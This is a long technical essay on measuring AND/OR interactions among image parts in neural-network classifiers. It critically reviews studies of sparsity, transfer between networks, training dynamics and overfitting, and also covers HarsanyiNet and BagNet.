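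A bigger problem is that there are few small sets. Nine parts form 36 pairs, and each pair can have an AND and an OR effect, so with the nine single parts there are 81 candidates. A dictionary of 100 can hold them all. If 83% of the salient interactions on each portrait were single parts and pairs, that dictionary would cover 83% even if every portrait had a different selection of them. The coverage of a dictionary of 20 or 30 would be much more informative.

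Coverage also doesn't measure how often the dictionary's entries apply. If a portrait has 40 salient interactions and the dictionary covers 83% of them, 33 of its 100 entries would be salient there and the other 67 would not.

The portraits are also alike, since they all show a face with glasses and the annotation lines up the parts. A single network will tend to give similar scores to similar pictures with the same parts hidden, and similar scores give similar effects. Li and Zhang needed similar inputs for noughts and crosses too. The game has eight winning lines, so they compared only final boards on which X had filled the same line. Nobody knows in advance which photographs should share a pattern.

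### The same interactions in different networks

To compare two networks on one image, Li and Zhang calculated the share of the first network's salient interactions that were also salient in the second. Some pairs had the same architecture but different starting weights, and others had different architectures. The share rose from about 50% to 95% as they raised the salience threshold for the first network. For random sets, it was usually below 5%.

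The exact figures are for four pairs of VGG networks that distinguish a handwritten 3 from other digits. Two of the pairs had adversarial training, which uses pictures altered slightly to mislead the network.

| Threshold in the first network, as a share of its largest effect | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, ordinary training | 61% | 77% | 87% | 91% | 94% | 95% |
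| VGG-13, adversarial training | 66% | 80% | 87% | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| VGG-16, ordinary training | 56% | 71% | 82% | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 62% | 76% | 85% | 91% | 94% | 96% |

Li and Zhang conclude that adversarial training makes interactions more transferable. The gain is 5 or 6 percentage points at the lowest threshold and nearly disappears at the highest. Each row covers a single pair of networks.

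The threshold for the second network stayed at 5%. An interaction at 30% of the largest effect in the first network therefore counted as shared if it reached 5% in the second. The two effects did not need to be similar in size or even have the same sign.

Random sets are again an easy baseline to beat. Suppose that each network has 25 salient interactions among nine parts, counting only ANDs. Two random lists of 25 from the 511 possible sets would share about 5%. But if all the salient interactions were single parts or pairs, there would be only 45 candidates, and two random lists would share 56%, which equals the lowest figure in the table. The comparison should therefore use random sets with the same mix of orders as the real ones.

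Such a control would probably not explain the values on the right-hand side of the table. In the example, the expected share stays at 56% no matter how few interactions remain on the first list, whereas the VGG pairs reach 95% to 98%. The strongest interactions seem to recur from one network to another, at least for an easy task that these networks perform almost perfectly.

### Effects in a consistent direction

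For each set, Li and Zhang counted the images of a category on which its effect was salient and positive, m⁺, and those on which it was salient and negative, m⁻. They call the following ratio its discrimination power:

β(S) = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻)

It is 1 if the sign never changes and 0.5 if the signs are evenly divided. The average, weighted toward frequent interactions, was usually above 0.8.

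If signs were random, the expected score would still be above 0.5. A set that is salient on only one image always scores 1, and the expected score is 0.75 for a set salient on two images and 0.62 for ten. The frequency weights reduce this inflation but don't remove it.

The proportion of positive effects also affects the consistency score. If 80% of all salient effects were positive, and the sign did not depend on which parts were involved, even frequent sets would score about 0.8. Shuffling the signs among each image's salient interactions and recalculating the average would show how much of the consistency is specific to particular sets.

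Calling this measure "discrimination" also overstates what it measures, because it compares images within one category. A pair of parts that raised the "eyeglasses" score on every portrait, with or without glasses, would get a perfect 1 but would not help tell the two groups apart.

### Networks with nothing regular to learn

In two further experiments Li and Zhang kept the arithmetic the same and damaged the training data. They used a table of wireless signal strengths, from which a small network has to work out a location. In one experiment they gave random labels to a growing share of the training examples, which forced the network to memorise them case by case. In the other they mixed each input with random noise:

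(1 − δ)x + δε

where ε is the noise and δ sets its strength, from 0 to 1. Both kinds of damage made the dictionaries cover fewer of the salient interactions and reduced the consistency of the signs.

This is better evidence against the objection than the high percentages. The formula was the same for every network, so the difference must come from the scores put into it. Random labels change those scores only by changing what the network learns. The result for input noise is harder to interpret. If the test examples were noisy too, they would have resembled one another less, and even a network with unchanged rules would have shown less transfer.

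Both experiments used tabular data, so they are not direct evidence about photographs. An image version would be simple. One could train two networks on the same portraits with shuffled labels and measure them with the same annotated parts and the same baseline. Any interactions they still shared could not come from knowledge of eyeglasses. (Li and Zhang also describe a case in which colour alone solves the task, and the network then makes little use of combinations.)

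Untrained image networks provide a partial control. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren and colleagues measured interactions among ten random patches before and during training, using several architectures and image collections. Networks with random weights had mostly medium-order interactions. Similarly, if all 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, the total size of the AND effects would peak at order 6, because there are many medium-sized sets and errors grow with order.

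Training moves the effects away from this pattern, so the distribution of orders in a trained network does not come from the arithmetic alone. However, Ren and colleagues compared only orders and did not test whether two untrained networks share particular interactions. Such networks might share quite a few, since a convolutional network with random weights already responds to edges and the outlines of masks.

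### Extracting interactions that several networks share

In 2024, Chen and colleagues, from the same group, found these results insufficient. They would not call interactions faithful units of a network's reasoning unless the extraction method could guarantee that different networks share them. One problem was that the score can be divided between AND and OR interactions in more than one way, so the same network and input can produce two different lists.

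Their method analyses several networks together and minimises

Σ_S max_i |I_i(S)| + α Σ_S Σ_i |I_i(S)|

where I_i(S) is the effect of S in network i, and the sums run over AND and OR effects alike. The first term is the penalty on the largest effect that any network has on a given set. Used alone, it would let unnecessary interactions in, because any smaller effect on the same set would be free. The second term therefore charges a little for every effect, with α between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues also give the networks a common AND–OR split and limit how far each may depart from it.

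For one sentence, a smaller and a larger version of BERT shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions under this method and 16 under the older one, which analyses each network alone. The only image test used a ResNet-20 and a VGG-16 trained to recognise the digit 3. These networks also shared more interactions under this method, especially low-order ones. The resulting lists were slightly less sparse than those from the older method.

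Some of that gain can come from the method itself. Suppose that classifier A gives 1 point for the eyes and 1 point for the nose, while classifier B gives 1 point only when both are visible. Analysed alone, A has two equally sparse descriptions. Analysed together with B, only one of them is cheapest:

| Description of A | Effects in A | Effect in B | Sum of the largest effects | Sum of all effects |
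|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | eyes 1, nose 1 | eyes AND nose 1 | 3 | 3 |
| With a pair | eyes AND nose 1, eyes OR nose 1 | eyes AND nose 1 | 2 | 3 |

The method selects the second description for any value of α, and the result is that A and B appear to share a conjunction of eyes and nose. This choice is legitimate because both descriptions fit A perfectly. But A scores the two parts independently, so the agreement with B doesn't show that A uses a conjunction.

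Joint extraction is thus useful for finding a common description of several networks, but much less useful for testing whether they have anything in common. Applying it to a trained network and an untrained one would show how much agreement the objective creates by itself. Plain AND effects avoid this problem because the scores determine them uniquely. Chen and colleagues found that networks share fewer plain AND effects than jointly extracted interactions, but this would be expected whether or not the additional agreement is real.

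The 2026 preprint uses the joint method to compare networks. Its main comparison uses two pairs of language models and counts an interaction as shared only if it has the same sign in both models. For images, Zhang and colleagues split the training photographs of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in half and trained one VGG-16 on each half. By total size, the network under study shared 42.7% of its positive effects and 31.6% of its negative effects with the other network.

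These two networks had no training photographs in common, so shared photographs can't explain their agreement. The result is well below the 95% for handwritten digits, even though the extraction favours agreement. The two figures measure different things, a share of total effect and a share of a list, but the gap is still a reason not to extend the digit results to ordinary photographs.

### Agreement without a conjunction

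Interactions might recur for reasons other than shared knowledge. The additive classifier that loses 1 point whenever it receives a black rectangle has an AND effect of 1 for eyes, nose and mouth together, although it treats the three parts separately. That effect is present and positive on every face, and any other network that reacts to black rectangles in the same way has it too. An artefact of the mask can therefore get a perfect score on all of Li and Zhang's comparisons between images and networks.

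Measuring the two networks with different baselines, such as black masks for one and blurred masks for the other, would test whether their interactions match because of a shared masking disturbance. Interactions that still match are less likely to come from that disturbance. Li and Zhang used a single baseline for each collection of images: zero for the digits, and the average over all images for portraits and birds.

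Two networks can have similar interactions because their scores under masking are similar. I(S) is a fixed sum of scores, so tables with the same scores have the same effects, and tables with nearly the same scores have similar low-order effects. The same applies to Walsh terms, which describe the scores in terms of odd and even numbers of visible parts. Two networks that respond alike to masking will also share their large Walsh terms, but few people would conclude that both networks compute whether the number of visible parts is odd.

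High transfer is therefore evidence that the networks behave similarly on masked pictures, but not that conjunctions are the units behind that behaviour. To support the stronger claim, researchers could compute AND effects and Walsh terms from the same scores, keep equally many of each, and compare how well they transfer. The comparison would have to allow for noise, which affects high-order AND effects more. In one of Li and Zhang's experiments, on a VGG-16 with deliberately disturbed digits, the effects' sensitivity to the disturbance rose from 0.81 for single parts to 14.89 for sets of six.

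### Objections to explanations of this general kind

Other researchers have published broader criticisms of explanations that compare a picture with a baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that give each feature one number and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

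Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for rich enough classes of models, including ordinary neural networks, two models can have identical attributions and behave in arbitrarily different ways near the input. Someone who knows only the attributions may do no better than chance at predicting whether increasing a feature raises the output. A score of zero also doesn't mean a feature is irrelevant. One of their examples is a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

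The theorems concern one number per feature, so they do not apply directly to a full set of interaction effects. Those effects determine the score of every masked picture, so they give an exact answer to any question about hiding parts. But Bilodeau and colleagues trace the failures partly to the baseline, which gives a method information about the model's behavior far from the input. This problem remains with the full set of effects, because masking tests each part in only two states, shown or hidden.

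Suppose one classifier returns e, the visibility of the eyes from 0 to 1, and another returns 3e − 2e². Both return 0 when the eyes are hidden and 1 when they are fully visible, so the eyes have an interaction effect of 1 in both. Fading the eyes by 10% lowers the first score to 0.90 but raises the second to 1.08, a difference that the interaction effects would not show.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the practical question first and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. A masking experiment does this for the question "what happens to the score if these parts disappear?" The raw scores already contain the answer, and the interactions make it easier to read.

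*Sum-of-Parts* also proves an impossibility result but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues assume complicated functions with many linear pieces, whereas *Sum-of-Parts* proves that scoring each feature separately fails even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Scoring groups of features can succeed on these functions. This is a good argument for scoring sets of parts, but it doesn't show which sets a trained network uses.

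In their paper on training, Ren and colleagues cite Rudin's warning that inaccurate explanations are harmful where the stakes are high, and Ghassemi and colleagues' argument that using explanation methods to support medical decisions is a "false hope". They also concede that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns. They then claim that sparsity, exact reconstruction, transfer and consistent signs together guarantee a faithful explanation. But all four are calculated from outputs, so the concession applies to them too.

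## Which combinations image networks learn during training

Networks with random weights have mostly medium-order interactions and trained ones don't, so the mix of orders must change during training. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tracked this change in LeNet, AlexNet and several VGG networks on four image collections. They trained each network for 512 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured interactions among ten randomly chosen patches.

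Researchers have described two phases of training. In the first, medium- and high-order interactions fade while low-order ones grow, until almost only low-order interactions remain. In the second, interactions of gradually higher order return. The researchers found the same sequence in two language models and a network for 3D shapes.

For their 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs. They computed the AND and OR effects for one validation image from each of the 200 classes at different points in training, and saw the two phases again.

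"Fade" here means a falling share of the total. A network's outputs become much larger during training, so these studies divide the strength at each order by the average over all orders. They also count only salient interactions, and the threshold rises with the gap between the network's scores on the complete and fully masked images. With a threshold of 3% of the gap, an effect of 0.05 is salient when the gap is 1 but not when it is 10. An interaction could therefore disappear from the results without getting any weaker. Absolute strengths would show whether training removes the random starting interactions or only makes them small relative to the others.

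### The link with overfitting

A network overfits when it learns details of its training images that don't help on new ones. The usual sign is a widening gap between its loss (average error) on training images and its loss on test images. For each network in the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues used the epoch when this gap began to widen as the boundary between the two phases, so the boundary coincides with the start of overfitting partly by definition.

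Most of the networks had only the lowest-order interactions just before the marked epoch. This is still a correlation, because other things, such as the network's confidence, also change late in training. The 2026 preprint likewise calls the relation between higher-order interactions and overfitting a "strong association". To test the link, one could train the same network on more images, which should delay overfitting, and see whether the higher-order interactions also return later.

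According to the 2024 study, test accuracy keeps rising after the second phase begins because the network learns useful and overfitted features at the same time. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* suggests treating a rise in high-order interactions on a training image as a sign of overfitting, and using it to decide which images to remove or when to stop training on a few hard ones. Stopping training for the whole network as soon as high-order interactions appear would lose some accuracy.

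### A theory based on noise

The same paper, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, attempts to prove that the two phases occur.

1. Write the output on each masked state as a sum of AND effects, and treat the effect of each set T as a weight w_T that the network has to learn. (OR effects follow by exchanging presence and absence.)
2. Treat training on one picture as a linear regression. The target is the fully trained network's output on every masked state, so the correct weights are that network's own interaction effects.
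3. Assume that the network's parameters contain noise, which makes the triggers noisy too. Since errors in an effect grow with its order, give the trigger of T a noise variance of 2^|T| σ².
4. Find the weights that minimise the expected squared error at a given noise level, and assume that the noise level falls as training continues.

Averaging over the noise turns the quantity to be minimised into

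average over S of (y_S − Σ_{T ⊆ S} w_T)² + σ² Σ_T 2^|T| w_T²

where y_S is the final network's output when the parts in S are visible. The second term is a penalty that doubles with each additional part. When σ² is large, it suppresses big sets the most. As σ² falls, they can return, and at σ² = 0 the solution is exactly the final network's effects.

Large sets are also at a disadvantage because a set of k parts is fully visible in only one of every 2^k masked states, so leaving it out of the regression adds little error. If the regression could use only one such set, it would keep a fraction 1/(1 + 4^k σ²) of the set's final effect. With σ² = 0.01, that fraction is 96% for one part, 61% for three parts and 2% for six.

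With all the sets available, smaller ones can partly stand in for larger ones. Take a classifier with two parts, eyes and nose, which after training will return 6 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. Minimising the expression above gives these effects:

| Noise level σ² | Eyes alone | Nose alone | Eyes and nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3.86 |
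| 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 5.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Partway through training, the eyes and the nose each seem to have a separate effect on the classifier's output, although neither does in the finished network. According to this theory, a low-order interaction seen early in training may therefore be a rough version of a later conjunction, not a simple pattern that the network learned separately.

Ren and colleagues state as a general proposition that the weight on low orders relative to high ones falls as the noise falls, and they check this numerically for different numbers of variables. They describe the first phase as the random starting interactions moving towards the solution for large σ², but the equations give only the end of that movement, not its path.

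The researchers tested the theory by comparing its predicted mix of orders with the actual mix at several epochs, for AlexNet and VGG networks on four image collections and for some language and 3D networks. The two matched well, but the researchers chose the noise level σ² that gave the best match at each epoch rather than measuring it. They also took the "correct" effects from the finished network, so the last epoch fits automatically. One adjustable number can still reproduce the whole mix of orders at the epochs in between, which is of some interest, but other penalties that grow with order and weaken over time might do so as well.

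The theory also can't identify overfitting by itself. Its targets are whatever the finished network learned, which probably includes overfitted patterns, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. The regression would treat a memorised conjunction of six patches the same as a useful one.

There is separate evidence that noise suppresses large combinations, or high-order interactions. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, studied Bayesian networks, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. They showed that such a network behaves much like an ordinary one with random noise added to its input and early layers. They also proved that this noise affects high-order interactions more than low-order ones, which makes the high-order ones harder to learn. In their experiments, the Bayesian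 networks had weaker high-order interactions than standard networks.

This comparison changes the amount of noise directly, so it supports the third step of the argument better than a correlation would. It doesn't show that noise declines during ordinary training. According to the paper, a Bayesian network can still learn complex combinations if the task requires them, by making its weights less uncertain.

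### Which interactions carry over to new data

If large combinations are a sign of overfitting, they should be less useful on new images. In the 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues tested this with the two VGG-16 networks trained on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet. The second network's training half served as test data for the first network. They assumed that the second network would learn the patterns useful on that half, so they counted an interaction as generalisable if both networks shared it.

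| Interactions | Share of the effect that carries over |
|---|---|
| Order 1 | over 70% |
| Order 6 | 32.75% |
| All positive | 42.7% |
| All negative | 31.6% |

After 8 epochs, most of the effect in the networks was in orders 1 and 2, and these interactions already carried over well.

The fall in overlap from order 1 to order 6 is weaker evidence than it appears, because chance overlap is higher when there are fewer possible interactions. If eight of the ten single patches had salient positive effects in each network, two random choices of eight would share 80% on average. With ten salient interactions among the 210 possible ANDs of order 6, two random choices would share only about 5%. Against baselines like these, 32.75% at order 6 would be more impressive than the higher overlap at order 1.

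Measurement error would also reduce agreement on large sets, even between networks that had learned the same combinations, because a small irregularity in the outputs produces errors more than five times as large at order 6 as at order 1. A useful comparison would be to train two networks on the same half of the images from different starting weights. If their order-6 interactions differed just as much, new data would explain little of the difference.

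Positive and negative effects may differ simply because random interactions make up a larger share of the negative total. Random interactions are equally likely to have either sign, so they add about the same amount to both totals. But on a correctly classified photograph, the effects usually have to add up to a rise in the score, which makes the positive total larger. Negative effects may also be more common at high orders, in which case order explains part of the difference between the signs.

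In another test, the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues averaged the interaction effects for each class and each order, once over training images and once over test images, and measured how far the two averages overlapped. The test covered the first ten classes and four networks, each trained on a different image collection. The overlap kept falling as the order rose. Some of this fall would probably also appear between two groups of training images, because averages of noisy effects differ between any two groups of images and high-order effects are noisier.

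The group has since revised its account. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) proposes that generalisable interactions weaken steadily as order increases, while non-generalisable ones are concentrated at medium orders, like the interactions in an untrained network. It argues that the rule "low orders generalise better" does not explain how networks represent the two kinds of interaction. The new proposal is more specific than that rule, and under it the generalisable share would not have to keep falling at the highest orders, where both kinds are weak.

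*Technical Report* (2025) tracks the share of interactions that generalise over the course of training, using a second network trained on the test set. Its example is a bird classifier that recognises flamingos by combining red features and a long beak, a pattern that should also work on new photographs. It again finds that more complex interactions often generalise poorly.

### The "representation bottleneck"

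An earlier result from the same group seems to contradict the findings above. In 2021, Deng and colleagues reported that image networks have strong low-order and high-order interactions but weak ones in between, which they called a representation bottleneck. They found this pattern in AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, and it was present throughout training in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10.

The contradiction comes from the word "order". Deng and colleagues used the multi-order interaction, whose order m is the number of other patches visible when two patches are tested together. Two patches interacted strongly when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the others were visible, and weakly when about half were. This pattern does not require large AND-interactions.

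For example, suppose that a classifier uses the nine CelebA parts, and that the left eye and nose have an AND effect of 7. Suppose also that each of the seven other parts forms a triple with them, with an effect of −2. If m of the other parts are visible, m of the triples are active, so the joint effect of the eye and nose is 7 − 2m:

| Other visible parts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
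| Joint effect | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
| Strength | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The eye and nose reinforce each other when the face is nearly blank and weaken each other when it is nearly complete. Their interaction is strong in both cases and weak in between, as in the bottleneck, although no AND-interaction here has more than three members. A network can therefore show the bottleneck even when its large combinations are weak.

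Deng and colleagues explain the bottleneck by cancellation. There are few possible contexts when almost everything is hidden or visible, but a huge number when half the patches are visible. If the training signals from different contexts are independent and average zero, they largely cancel in the middle. For n variables, the strength of learning at context size m is then proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √(n − 2 choose m)

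With ten variables, this falls to 6% of its starting value at m = 5 and rises again to 11% at m = 8. For real photographs, the formula would give results that are far too weak at middle values of m, so Deng and colleagues replaced n with a smaller number when comparing it with their measurements. They justify the smaller number by pointing to redundancy in a network's features.

The measure involves the same kind of cancellation, because it averages the joint effect over all contexts of a given size before taking the absolute value. If the outputs on all masked versions of a ten-part picture were independent random numbers, the typical strength at m = 4 would be 12% of the strength at m = 0 or m = 8. So a bottleneck would appear even without learning, although the AND effects of such random outputs are strongest at medium orders. Taking absolute values before averaging would show whether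 interactions in half-visible pictures are missing or only cancel out.

### Experiments that change the training

In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues gave wrong labels to 0.17% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained VGG networks on the altered datasets. A network can fit a wrongly labelled digit only by memorising it. The researchers compared 100 of the wrongly labelled images with 100 ordinary ones and found interactions of much higher order on the wrongly labelled images.

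The experiment is an intervention, since the researchers chose which images the network would have to memorise. The result also makes sense. A partly hidden 7 that is mislabelled as a 2 still looks like the many correctly labelled 7s, so the network may answer 2 only when nearly the whole picture is visible. The experiment is good evidence that memorising an image produces high-order interactions, but it doesn't show that they generally come from memorising, because some real patterns may also depend on many parts of an image.

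Deng and colleagues instead added terms to the training loss that encouraged or discouraged interactions at chosen context sizes, then compared the networks' classification accuracy. The accuracy figures are percentages, and the Tiny-ImageNet networks used 50 of the dataset's 200 classes.

| Network and images | Normal training | Mainly low order | Mainly middle order | Mainly high order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
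| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.52 | 86.97 | 86.65 | 88.68 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90.50 | 89.99 | 90.29 | 90.84 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 90.61 | 89.74 | 90.03 | 90.79 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 56.00 | 58.68 | 53.88 | 56.12 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 56.16 | 55.60 | 55.84 | 55.36 |
| VGG-19, Tiny-ImageNet | 52.56 | 55.04 | 53.36 | 53.28 |

No change moved the accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points, and the high-order networks did slightly better than the normal ones in five of the six cases. If relying on high orders were enough to cause serious overfitting, they should have done worse. But order here again means context size, and a pair can interact strongly in large contexts without being part of any large AND-interaction, as the eye-and-nose example shows. A more direct test would be to penalise large AND-interactions during training and then measure test accuracy.

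In another experiment, however, encouraging high orders and discouraging low ones made networks less resistant to attack. Deng and colleagues tested four networks on two collections of tabular data by making small deliberate changes to the inputs. Accuracy under attack fell from 38% to 7% in one network, from 39% to 2% in another, and by about five points in each of the other two. These results are for accuracy under attack, not performance on ordinary new data.

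Li and Zhang trained an AlexNet, a ResNet-18 and a VGG-13 to distinguish birds from patches of background. They also trained the same architectures on a version of the task in which they had coloured all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red, so that colour alone gave the answer. For both versions, they calculated how much of the total salient effect came from sets of more than two patches. This share was usually low for the networks trained on the coloured pictures, so these networks made little use of such combinations.

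Li and Zhang conclude that these networks had collapsed into simple models without interactions between patches. The measure can't fully support this, because it groups pairs with single patches, so pairs may still have mattered. It does rule out the possibility that any one blue patch was enough for "bird". In that case, the score would have been a single OR-interaction among all the patches, and the share from large sets would have been high. The networks more likely added up the evidence from separate patches.

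The coloured birds also show that low order is not always a sign of good generalisation. A network that relies on blue patches would do very well on new pictures coloured in the same way, and its interactions would probably also appear in a second network trained on such pictures. But the first network would have learned little that helps it recognise a brown bird.

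## Single neurons, scrambled images and patch-by-patch classifiers

Zhang and colleagues assign interactions to the network as a whole, in contrast to research on individual neurons and circuits. In their 2026 preprint, they also claim that neurons do not carry over between images and networks as interactions do, which would make interactions more fundamental than neurons. However, their transfer experiments measure only interactions, so they provide no comparable figure for neurons.

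A network can produce an AND-interaction without an AND neuron. Suppose one neuron returns 1 when the eyes are visible, a second returns 1 when the nose is visible, and a third returns 1 when at least one of the two is visible. The network adds the first two and subtracts the third. Its output is 0 with neither part visible, 1 − 1 = 0 with one, and 2 − 1 = 1 with both. This is a pure AND-interaction, although the only neuron that combines the two parts computes an OR.

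The reverse can happen when a network adds the outputs of an AND neuron and an OR neuron. Its score is 0, 1 or 2 when zero, one or two parts are visible, so the score is additive and the subset formula finds no joint effect. Masking can't distinguish this network from one that scores the two parts separately, but inspecting the neurons can.

### A car detector built from wheels and windows

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied circuits in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A circuit is a small group of features and the weights that connect them. One neuron in a middle-to-late layer responds to cars, using features from the previous layer that detect windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

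This sounds like a conjunction, but the weights alone don't settle it. A neuron in this network adds up its weighted inputs and returns zero if the total is negative. Suppose a simplified car neuron computes max(0, 3 × windows + 3 × wheels − b), where b is a threshold. The interaction between the windows and the wheels depends on b:

| Threshold b | Windows only | Wheels only | Both | Effect of the pair |
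|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0 the neuron just adds up evidence, and with a threshold of 3 it is a perfect AND. To find out which is closer to how the neuron behaves, one could mask parts of a car photograph and use the neuron's activation as the output score. The subset formula works on any number read from a network, so the two kinds of research are easier to combine than the contrast in the preprint suggests.

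In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear together. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A search for one neuron per interaction would therefore often fail, even in a network whose circuits people can read. Still, the claim that ten neurons encode a pattern is much more specific than the claim that the entire network does.

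The circuit work also has some evidence that neurons recur across networks. Olah and colleagues found neurons that detect curves, and others that detect boundaries between fine and coarse detail, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a ResNet. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it covers only simple features from early layers. It is still a reason to doubt the claim that interactions transfer between networks but neurons don't, until somebody measures both on the same networks.

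### HarsanyiNet, a network made of ANDs

A network can have an AND in every unit if its designers build it that way. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, did this in order to compute Shapley values quickly. Quanshi Zhang is one of the authors. Each unit in a HarsanyiNet takes its input from a selected set of earlier units, called its children, in three steps:

1. Compute a weighted sum of the children's values.
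2. Multiply the sum by 1 if every child is non-zero, and by 0 otherwise.
3. Replace a negative result with zero.

The second step is the gate. In the network's first block, the children are the input variables, and a masked variable is zero. Masking a variable therefore sets every first-block unit that uses it to zero, then every unit that uses one of those, and so on. A unit covers all the variables that its children cover, and it is zero when any of them is masked. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in all the blocks.

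For example, let unit A cover the eyes and nose, with a value of 2, and let unit B cover the nose and mouth, with a value of 1. Unit C has A and B as children and adds them, so its value is 3 and it covers all three parts. If the output is A + B + C, the complete face scores 6. Masking the mouth sets B to zero, which shuts C's gate, and the score falls to 2. Without the gate, C would have a value of 2 and the score would be 4.

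The units give the AND effects directly: 2 for eyes and nose, 1 for nose and mouth, and 3 for all three. Because only one set of AND effects reproduces the outputs, the subset formula must return the same numbers. Computing the Shapley values then takes a single run of the network, since each unit's contribution is divided equally among the variables it covers. On images with 12 selected variables, Chen and colleagues compared these values with those from the usual calculation over all masked states and found errors of around 0.0000001.

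Training also determines which children each unit has. A gate that is either open or shut provides little signal for training, so Chen and colleagues use a smooth version that rises gradually with the children's values but is still exactly zero if any child is zero.

| Images | HarsanyiNet accuracy (%) | Comparison network | Its accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.16 | Deep ShapNet | 93.85 |
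| CIFAR-10 | 89.34 | Deep ShapNet | 73.51 |
| Oxford Flowers-102 | 95.48 | ResNet-50 | 97.9 |
| COVIDx (chest X-rays) | 96.75 | COVID-Net CXR-2 | 96.3 |

Deep ShapNet is easy to beat because it is an earlier design for computing Shapley values quickly. Ordinary networks are a better comparison. Of those that Deng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, AlexNet did slightly worse than HarsanyiNet and VGG-16 did slightly better. A HarsanyiNet takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters.

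In the CIFAR-10 network, the input variables are the 256 positions of a 16 by 16 grid of features. The network has ten blocks with one unit per position, counting all the channels at a position as one unit because they share their children. It can therefore have at most 2,560 interactions, out of 2 to the power 256 possible sets. So a fairly short list of ANDs is enough to classify small photographs about as well as an older convolutional network does. The list is short only in the number of sets, though. The network computes the size of each effect in a complicated way from what the covered positions contain.

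The results for flowers and X-rays are weaker evidence. For these images, the HarsanyiNet takes its input features from a layer of a trained VGG-16 where each position depends on a window at least 100 pixels wide. Its units are true ANDs of these features, but not of separate parts of the picture, because blacking out one small region changes many features and may set none of them to zero.

These results don't show that ordinary networks contain AND units. Chen and colleagues measured a ResNet-32 and a VGG-16 trained on handwritten digits, using eight regions of each image, and found that most interaction effects were close to zero. This repeats the group's sparsity finding, but it doesn't test whether any neuron falls to zero when part of its region is masked. HarsanyiNet is evidence that a classifier can work this way, but an ordinary network with similar accuracy might work quite differently.

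### Classifiers that add up small patches

A classifier can also do well when distant parts of an image have hardly any joint effect on its output. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) changed ResNet-50 so that each final feature depends on only one small patch of the image. The resulting network, BagNet, scores every patch for every class and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches are.

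With patches 17 pixels wide, BagNet put the correct class among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With patches 33 pixels wide, it reached 87.6%. The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the picture. Before deep learning, similar hand-designed classifiers had reached at most 75%.

A BagNet-33 logit can have an AND effect for a set of regions only if a single 33-pixel patch overlaps all of them, so it cannot have one for the eyes, nose and mouth in a large portrait. If the output is log odds instead, the conversion from logits could still create joint effects between distant regions.

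Brendel and Bethge give examples of what such a network learns. BagNet recognises the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It recognises flamingos by their beaks and so confuses them with storks. Five separate wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

Brendel and Bethge then tested whether standard networks also add up their evidence. They divided each photograph into a grid and chose every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the picture. They replaced each chosen square with its own average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In an additive network, the separate drops in the logit add up to the joint drop. They calculated the correlation between the summed drops and the joint drop across tests, and concluded that VGG-16 has few interactions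 between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks had more of these interactions.

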